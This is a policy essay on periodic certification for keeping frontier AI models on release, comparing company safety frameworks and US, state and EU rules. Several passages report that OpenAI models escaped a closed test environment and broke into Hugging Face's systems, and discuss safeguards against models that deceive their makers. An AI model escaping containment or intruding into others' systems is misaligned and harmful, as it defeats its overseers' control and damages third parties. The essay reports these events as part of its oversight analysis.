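# Periodic certification as a condition for the continued release of AI models

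## What it means to certify a model that is already released

Under periodic certification, a continuing benefit depends on someone formally stating, at set intervals, that certain conditions still hold. Legislatures have attached it to foreign aid, and regulators use versions of it in product safety and environmental auditing. For artificial intelligence, the benefit would be continued release, meaning that a model stays available to users after its launch. The idea mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computing used to train them.

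A model that passed every test on launch day can become more dangerous even if nobody alters it. Users build better software around it that lets it operate tools and work through long tasks, and attackers learn which phrasings get past its filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. After launch, the developer also updates the model, adds features and moves staff to other work.

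### One certification cycle

A company that runs a frontier model on its own servers and sells access to it might need a new certificate every six months to keep the model on release. To get one, it would have to show that the filters that block help with biological weapons still withstand attack by skilled testers. It would also have to protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to a named security standard and have disclosed every serious incident since the last certificate.

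Two months before the deadline, the company begins to gather evidence. Its staff repeat the capability tests with the newest tools, outside testers attack the filters, and the security team collects records of who had access to the weights. The certifier compares this evidence with the conditions. If, for example, the testers have found a way to disguise a question about a pathogen so that the filter misses it, the certifier refuses to sign. If the company repairs the filter before the deadline and the testers confirm the repair, the certifier issues a certificate for the next six months and the model stays available.

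If the deadline passes before a certificate is issued, the lapse rule determines whether release stops automatically or continues until someone acts. Someone may also have the power to grant a waiver, which allows release to continue even though the company does not meet the conditions. The company would have an obvious reason to ask for one if a hospital network depended on the model.

The company in this example is the certified party, which must meet the conditions. The certifier states whether it has met them, and the decider can then continue or withdraw the release. One agency might be both certifier and decider. When a developer certifies its own conduct, this is called self-certification. The public is also involved because users and bystanders bear the risk, but they cannot inspect the logs or repeat the tests, and they can contest a certificate only if somebody publishes the grounds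 for it.

### Approvals, reports, audits and certificates

People often use "certification" loosely for several kinds of oversight, most of which leave a released model where it is.

Approval before launch is a single decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends for or against deployment, and senior management decides. Governments can also restrict or delay deployment. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper from an American advocacy group, the Trump administration in June 2026 effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Whoever makes such a decision has the most leverage on the day it is made. OpenAI promises to look again if it significantly changes the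 conditions of deployment or finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, but the company itself has to notice these events, and no fixed date requires a review.

A reporting duty can set the date for certifying a model that is already released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly released models. Each report must describe the main threats, the evidence about what the models can do and the protections in place, and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The schedule and content are close to those of periodic certification, but the policy does not automatically end a model's release if a report is late or unfavourable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether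 the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous. If a model's continued release depended on their approval of the report, this would be self-certification.

Anthropic's policy provides for a form of audit in which external reviewers receive a Risk Report with few or no redactions and are asked to publish their commentary within 30 days. They may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. The company must commission a full review only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic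 also let the Trust request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer who finds the risk unacceptable can only say so. The finding may embarrass the company, alarm its staff or prompt a regulator to act, but the model can remain on release in the meantime.

Here, a certificate means an approval without which a model's release must end. It can rest on the same tests and reports as an audit, and an auditor may well issue it. After a damning audit, the developer may keep the model available unless someone finds the authority and the will to stop it, but after a certificate is refused, the developer can lawfully do so only with a waiver or under a lapse rule that gives it more time.

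### Hosted models and open weights

Periodic certification assumes that the developer still controls the model. The developer of a hosted model does, because its own computers run the model and return an answer each time a user sends a question. It therefore releases the model again with every request. If a certifier refuses to certify the model, the developer can tighten a filter overnight, close a customer's account or switch the model off.

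An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer releases it once, by publishing the files, and other people can then run copies on their own machines and train them further. Nobody can recall those copies, so a later refusal to certify the model could affect only what the developer or a cloud company still does, such as offering the files or running the model for paying customers.

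Developers must then rely on the tests they run before publication. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment of a model out of date. It also says that its testers should tailor their work to the access outsiders will have, for example by fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen material) if the company plans to publish the weights. If testers miss a danger in January and find it in July, the company can still act on a hosted model, but not on copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

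### Why a first commitment may not last

Even for hosted models, a published promise to keep a model safe may not be enough, because the developer can change it. Since September 2023 developers have made many such promises, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine had set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and all twelve had provided for changing their frameworks.

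ARI alleges that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so its summary needs checking against the texts, which show several different things happening.

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to pause training of more powerful models if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic openly rewrote this promise after making smaller changes to the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that haste lowers the quality of testing. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders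 working for a state, and called this a minor revision. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that same month.

The large change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or when all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe.

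Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had already appeared. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since a RAND report had judged the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The company added that a developer who paused alone might let those with the weakest protections set the pace.

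Critics read the same text as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely took this view, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) were milder in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, noting that Anthropic had removed its unilateral pause commitments but crediting it with explaining why at length.

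The explanation is a serious one, but Anthropic says it recognised from the start that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped governments would have stepped in by then. The promise did lead the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, at what it calls reasonable cost, but the company backed away from the promise before the more demanding safeguards were due.

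OpenAI's best-documented case is a dispute over how to interpret its framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to receive that rating, because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. When OpenAI uses a model with that rating internally on a large scale, the framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model deceives its makers or works against them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had thereby broken a California law that holds large developers to their own frameworks.

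OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability but conceded that it had only proxy tests for it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

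The framework gives some support to both sides, but more to the critics. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk, but the neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such qualification. Whatever OpenAI meant in 2025, it settled the meaning in a document it published with the model.

A second dispute followed in July, after OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework has a higher rating, Critical, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached that rating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading of the definition but saw room for argument,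 because it refers to exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels". That phrase appears in only one of two alternative tests. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it thought the models had met the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found a small change in wording that bears directly on continued release. In the earlier version, the company said that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new study of the threats. In the later version, the company said it "may be updated" if monitoring after release makes that seem necessary. The researchers found no clear justification for such changes, but they caution that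 a company can weaken its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

The later Google DeepMind text also lets the company weigh its risks against those that competitors already impose. OpenAI had adopted a related clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. With Anthropic's revision, all three leading developers had tied at least some of their commitments to the conduct of the others.

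The frameworks can still affect what a company does. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might be Critical. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was keeping its largest planned training run of one kind on hold and was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching the Critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had rated at that level.

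Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause even where its policy did not require it, and on 30 November it used that freedom. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both companies made real sacrifices, on terms and for periods they set themselves. The pauses affected training, internal research and future launches, whereas periodic certification concerns the models that people are already using.

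## Which AI rules require repeated proof, and what happens if it is missing

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have set duties and deadlines for frontier models that developers cannot change on their own. Their laws require developers to report on a schedule and fine those that do not, but a model stays on release after a late or damning report unless an official decides to act. A registration form in Illinois is close to an exception, but it covers only a company's owners, offices and contact details. The bills before Congress would give the government more power to stop a model, mostly at launch or in an emergency.

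### Quarterly summaries and annual reviews

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists an annual update of the framework among the main duties, though a developer may review its framework and decide that nothing needs to change.

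According to a California Legislature analysis, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can specify a different reasonable schedule. Internal use means work inside the company, such as having a model write code for its successor. The summaries need not cover how customers use a released model, which periodic certification would have to check.

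SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model or substantially modifies one. The law sets no date for a repeat report, so a developer could sell a model for two years without substantially changing it and not have to report on it again in that time. The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation (California Legislature, 2025).

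New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for AI companies and their business partners. Large developers must publish a framework, review it every year and report serious incidents. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

California came closer to periodic certification in 2024. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 1047 was a stricter version of SB 53 that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to undergo an outside audit each year and to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would also have barred them from offering a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of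 critical harm. A missing statement would not by itself have ended a model's release, but the state would have had a signed statement each year to check against that ban.

The milder approach has since spread. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS see an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports a likely reason. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates.

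### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, and to other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls, including whether the staff in charge of the framework have real authority. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted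 copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Suppose a company's framework promises that testers will attack its biological-weapons filter every month, and the company quietly stops the tests in March. The auditor would record the deviation, the company's explanation and a recommendation to resume, and the lead auditor would sign to certify the audit's results. The Attorney General could then sue, because failing to follow one's own framework is itself a violation, punishable by up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. No one certifies the model itself, and it would stay available throughout.

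The auditor could record this deviation only because the company had promised monthly tests. SB 315 lists the subjects that a framework must address, such as risk thresholds, safeguards and security, but lets the developer choose most of the standards. The developer may change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expected a bad audit could therefore lower its own standard first. Publicity or the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk might deter it, but if it went ahead, the auditor would measure it against the weaker standard.

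Skipping the audit altogether would not cost much either. If the Attorney General counted each missed audit as one violation, a company that missed three years of audits would owe at most $7 million in total, and every company under this duty has revenue above $500 million a year. The Act provides for a lawsuit to collect penalties but does not specifically empower the Attorney General to order a model off the market.

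### Six-month updates in Europe

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce those risks for as long as the models are on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one recognised way to show that they comply.

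A signatory sends the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for these models, a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. This is closer to periodic certification than anything in the state laws, because in each update the signatory must justify a conclusion about the risks of a model that people are already using.

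A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last update, or if the developer will launch a more capable model within a month. Under the first exception alone, a developer could skip the update for a model that had become more dangerous only because attackers had learned to get past its filters. The Code covers that case separately by requiring an update whenever the developer has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, but this requirement, like OpenAI's framework, depends on the developer noticing the change.

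The AI Office does not issue an approval that expires at the end of the six months. A developer that reports late may face a fine, which under the Act can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. The European Union can therefore end a model's release, which none of the state audit and reporting rules provides for, but release continues unless the Commission decides to act.

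### A voluntary deadline in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

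A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, regardless of what the auditor later finds. Missing the deadline breaks no law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, replied that moral authority was not enough against the profit motive and global competition. He has since introduced a licensing bill.

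### Verifiers and stop orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would apply the Illinois model nationally and add a stronger check on the largest companies. All large developers would have to provide quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months.

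The verifier would judge whether the company's protections are good enough, regardless of what the company promises in its framework. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how likely each is. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

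The verifier would send its report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe the repairs it had made or planned, and the verifier would then have seven days to sign an opinion on whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later concluded that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have a week to file a supplementary report.

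The signed opinion is the closest thing in the bill to a safety certificate, but a model's release does not depend on it. A company that received an unfavourable opinion and passed it on correctly would have met the reporting rules. The Under Secretary could later issue regulations on when a company must take corrective action. A company that failed to hire a verifier could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

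To stop a model on safety grounds, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an emergency order based on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could include any serious and foreseeable risk that exists today, but the ordinary meaning of "imminent" is narrower. The narrower meaning fits the rest of the bill better, because verifiers must refer a failure to the Secretary within 72 hours only if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some failures do not. Under that reading, if a verifier found that a filter had weakened until the model's risks outweighed its benefits, but saw no sign of a coming attack, the model would fail the bill's standard and still remain available.

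This part of the bill puts time limits on stop orders. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and if the developer asks for a hearing on it, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding, based on current facts, that the danger remains. The government would therefore have to justify keeping a model off the market about four times a year, while the model's release would need no renewal.

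These limits protect companies from an official who acts on a hunch or a grudge. Defiance carries penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to up to ten years in prison.

The verifiers' reports would also be slow to arrive. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, a company would have up to a year to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. These periods add up to two years, even if licensing took no time.

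The July text would have blocked new state rules, including any requirement that a developer obtain certification or other approval as a condition of releasing a model. Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, according to her summary of a revised bill, dated 19 November, the bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A state could then add its own certification requirement. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards, though the government would be able to block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

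### Approval before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verifiers evaluate the model. They see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

Their account of the MONITOR Act mentions neither an expiry date for the approval nor a duty to renew it, so on that description the Act requires approval only before launch. The Act would still be easier than the reporting laws to turn into periodic certification, because release already depends on somebody's consent. Congress would only have to give the approval an end date and specify what an applicant must show to renew it.

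The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, could also enforce limits on how fast companies' models grow more capable.

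Evaluators who were in the building every day might notice a weakening safeguard sooner than an annual auditor would, and their presence could partly replace a renewal date. But the stopping power that Hashim and colleagues describe applies mainly to release decisions and emergencies. They consider the draft the strongest of the three bills and call its timetable its biggest problem. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months. Under its current policy, Anthropic would publish between three and six Risk Reports in that time.

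The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and deals only with shutdown. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. A company with no incidents to report would not have to renew a safety case. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered OpenAI's earlier breach of Hugging Face, which began in such a test.

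Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate, with reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which was published in October and has not yet been introduced as a bill. Congress would charter companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

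The rule appears to mean that a company that failed to win reapproval would lose its right to operate, along with every model it ran. Approval would therefore lapse unless renewed, but only after ten years, which is a very long interval for this technology. Ten years before Jayapal published her framework, the launch of ChatGPT was still six years away. Reapproval would also apply to the whole company, so if one model were dangerous, Congress would have to either renew the charter anyway or shut down a business that many customers relied on.

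Under the framework's shorter deadline, executives would certify their own company's safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement could face prosecution, but one who honestly believed in a weak safeguard would face little risk of a perjury charge. The published description includes no provision for suspending the charter or taking a model off the market if a certification is missed or unfavourable.

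None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 must start again in the next one, which AP reports Democrats will control.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What must be shown | How often | By whom, to whom | Does release stop without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Risk from internal use; a reviewed framework | Every 3 months; every year | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services; developer to the public | No. Fines up to $1 million |
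| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A reviewed framework | Every year | Developer to the public | No. Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audit (from 2028) | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Every year | Outside auditor to the developer, which informs the state and the public | No. Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure statement (from January 2027) | Owners, offices and contacts | Every year | Developer to the emergency management agency | Operating becomes unlawful, at $1,000 a day |
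| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Why the model's risks are acceptable | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Signatory to the AI Office | Only if the Commission intervenes. Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Safety, as auditors assess it | External auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Internal and external auditors | No |
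| FRONTIER Act, July text, verification (proposed) | That benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every 6 months | Licensed verifier to the Commerce Department and the developer | Only by emergency order. Fines up to $1 million a day for having no verifier |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, disclosure statement (proposed) | Owners, offices and contacts | Every year | Developer to the Commerce Department | Operating becomes unlawful, at $10,000 a day |
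| MONITOR Act (proposed) | That the model merits approval | Before release | Developer, through verifiers, to a new regulator | Release cannot begin without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | That the model meets government standards | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators to the Commerce Department | The Secretary can block it |
| Jayapal's charter framework (not yet a bill) | Fitness for a charter; safety and compliance | Every 10 years; every quarter | Company to Congress or a new authority; executives, under penalty of perjury | Without a charter the company cannot operate |

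### When an expired form makes release unlawful

The disclosure statement already has the legal structure of a certificate. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement on file. The developer must renew it every year, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. If the statement lapses, operating the model becomes unlawful without any investigation or order. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains a nearly identical nationwide rule.

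The Illinois General Assembly used this structure for a simple registry. The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, three contacts, and owners with at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a public one. It omits test results, safeguards, incidents and the findings of the annual audit. A developer could therefore renew its statement after a very poor audit, as long as it filled in the form correctly, filed it on time and paid the fee.

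The penalty is also similar in size to a registry's. After notice and a hearing, the Illinois agency can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. That comes to $365,000 for a full year, less than 0.1% of the rule's revenue threshold. The federal version would charge $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. It also has a stronger remedy. The Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce that part of the bill, and a court could order a developer with no current statement to stop operating its model until it filed one.

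Illinois already requires an annual filing and bans operating without a current one. To turn the filing into a safety certificate, legislators would have to require evidence about the model, let someone reject the filing when the evidence is poor, and raise the penalty enough that no developer would choose to pay it instead of complying.

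## How a renewal date keeps up pressure

A permanent approval stops working as a reward once the company has it. The company can release its model whether or not it keeps testing its filters, so further testing and security work costs money and earns nothing unless an official opens a case. If the certificate expires after a year, the company has to satisfy the certifier again to keep its customers, so part of next year's income depends on what it does this year.

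*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) explains why it helps to split a bargain into instalments. In its example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated, and since both know this, they may never make the deal. If they make a series of small contributions instead, each can test the other while risking little money, and stop as soon as the other stops. A permanent approval is like paying the whole million at once, whereas a six-month certificate lets the government grant permission in pieces and withhold the next piece from a developer that has stopped complying.

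Lenders use the same method. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, a 2018 paper, describes how they threaten to cut off borrowers who default, and how they start new borrowers on small loans that grow with repayment. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) tested the effect of future benefits with a major South African lender, which mailed 58,000 offers to former clients. After they had agreed to a loan, some borrowers learned that they would get favourable rates on future loans if they stayed in good standing. Because they had already agreed to borrow, the offer of better rates could not have attracted more reliable borrowers, so any improvement in repayment had to come from a change in behaviour.

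Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of such a change. They estimated that roughly 13% to 21% of defaults came from moral hazard, meaning that borrowers with less to lose made less effort to repay. An AI company is very different from a person with a consumer loan, but the estimate is useful partly because it implies that most defaults had other causes. A renewal date would likewise do little to help a developer that wants to comply but cannot build a working filter.

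### When compliance pays

Let c be the monthly cost of compliance and T the number of months between certificates. A company that ignores the conditions for a whole interval saves cT. Let d be the chance that the certifier detects the breach, r the chance that a detected breach leads to refusal, and L the company's loss from refusal. Compliance pays when

cT ≤ d × r × L

Suppose compliance costs $10 million a month, a certificate lasts 12 months, the certifier detects 60% of breaches and refusal would cost the company $500 million. Compliance costs $120 million per certificate. If the certifier refuses half of the companies it catches (r = 0.5), a company that cheats can expect to lose 0.6 × 0.5 × 500 = $150 million, so complying is cheaper. If the certifier refuses only 30% of them (r = 0.3), the expected loss drops to $90 million and cheating is cheaper. The break-even point is r = 0.4.

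With a six-month certificate, the company would save only $60 million by cheating for one interval. Its expected loss would still be $90 million at r = 0.3, so complying would again be more profitable, even though the certifier was no stricter.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar condition to India's data protection law. In its example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and a company that is caught pays a 2.5 billion fine and loses another 1 billion from damage to its reputation. Compliance pays as long as the combined chance of a breach and a penalty is above 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine, which follows when compliance costs so little compared with the penalty. In the frontier model example, a year of compliance costs almost a quarter of L, so the combined chance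 of detection and refusal must reach 24% for compliance to pay.

The loss can also be too small to deter a company. If L were only Illinois's $1 million fine for a first violation, a company whose compliance costs $10 million a month would save money by skipping a single month, even if it were certain to be caught and fined.

### What the condition leaves out

The shorter interval restored the incentive only because L stayed at $500 million. That assumption is reasonable if refusal ends release for good, or if customers who leave for a rival do not come back. If refusal keeps the model off the market only until the next renewal date, the company might lose only half as much under a six-month certificate. With L at $250 million and r at 0.3, the expected loss would be $45 million, less than the $60 million cost, so the company would still gain by cheating.

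The condition also assumes that a compliant company always gets its certificate. If the certifier wrongly refused one compliant company in ten, compliance would bring an expected loss of $50 million on top of its cost of $120 million. The total of $170 million is more than the $150 million that a cheating company expects to lose at r = 0.5. Wrongful refusals can therefore remove the incentive to comply, just as lenient certification can.

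Companies also discount future losses. At a rate of 20% a year, an expected loss of $150 million at the end of a 12-month interval is worth $125 million at the start. That is only slightly more than the cost of compliance, though the company would discount some of that cost too.

A company that does not expect to apply again has even less reason to care about the next date. Axelrod (2000) explains that selfish players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation through strategies such as Tit for Tat, in which a player cooperates first, then copies the other's last move. They have an incentive to cooperate because they do not know when the game will end. A developer often does know, because it decides when to retire a model. If it plans to withdraw a model in May, it loses nothing when the certifier refuses a certificate in June. The certifier would have to threaten to withhold something the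 developer will still want after that, such as permission to release the model's successor.

Reputational damage can add to L, or hurt a company that never faces a certifier. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI users who adopt a product and then decide whether to continue based on what happened last time, where each check they make lowers their payoff. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists monitor developers and tell users which ones cut corners. In both models, developers may have a reason to behave well without a formal regulator, but users have to learn of misconduct and react to it. Similarly, *AI Certification* (2021) says that organisers of voluntary schemes may need to teach customers to penalise companies that fail. Publishing a refusal would help, because few customers could test a filter against biological weapons themselves.

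Many executives and engineers also want their models to be safe for reasons unrelated to the certificate, so their company may comply even when it would benefit from cheating. The certifier cannot easily tell such a company from one that complies only because of the next renewal date, which is a reason to keep the incentive to comply strong for both.

Both d and r also depend on T. A certifier who examines a full year of records has more chances to find a breach than one who examines three months, and a certifier who signs the same form every few weeks may stop reading it closely.

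### Who has to act when the date passes

A deadline can pass before the certifier has decided anything. If release then ends by default, the company loses revenue during any delay, so it has good reason to file early and answer questions quickly. If release continues by default, an official who wants to stop the model has to do the work, and the company gains from every extra hearing. If refusal would cost the company $500 million over a year, each month of delay is worth about $42 million to it, which can justify spending heavily on lawyers to prolong the process.

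The lapse rule can also determine whether the compliance condition is met. Suppose again that the certifier refuses half of the companies it catches. If refusal ends release, the expected loss from cheating is $150 million. If release continues until a decider acts, and the decider acts on 60% of refusals, the expected loss falls to $90 million. Cheating is then more profitable than complying, even though the certifier is as strict as before.

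Legislatures face the same choice when they give a law an expiry date. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if nobody acts, since a legislature can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. But passing any law takes so much effort that the difference matters greatly. Opponents can usually block a renewal more easily than they can win a repeal. Elbridge Gerry made this argument about a tax on imports in the first American Congress, saying that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block its repeal.

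The United States later applied both lapse rules to a single benefit, the sanctions relief that Iran received under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) describes the arrangement. Every 90 days the president had to certify that Iran was complying and that continued relief was vital to American national security. If he did not, relief continued, but party leaders in Congress had 60 days to introduce a bill to restore sanctions, which would be considered under accelerated rules. Separately, the president had to keep renewing the orders that suspended the sanctions, some every 120 days and others about every six months, or relief would end.

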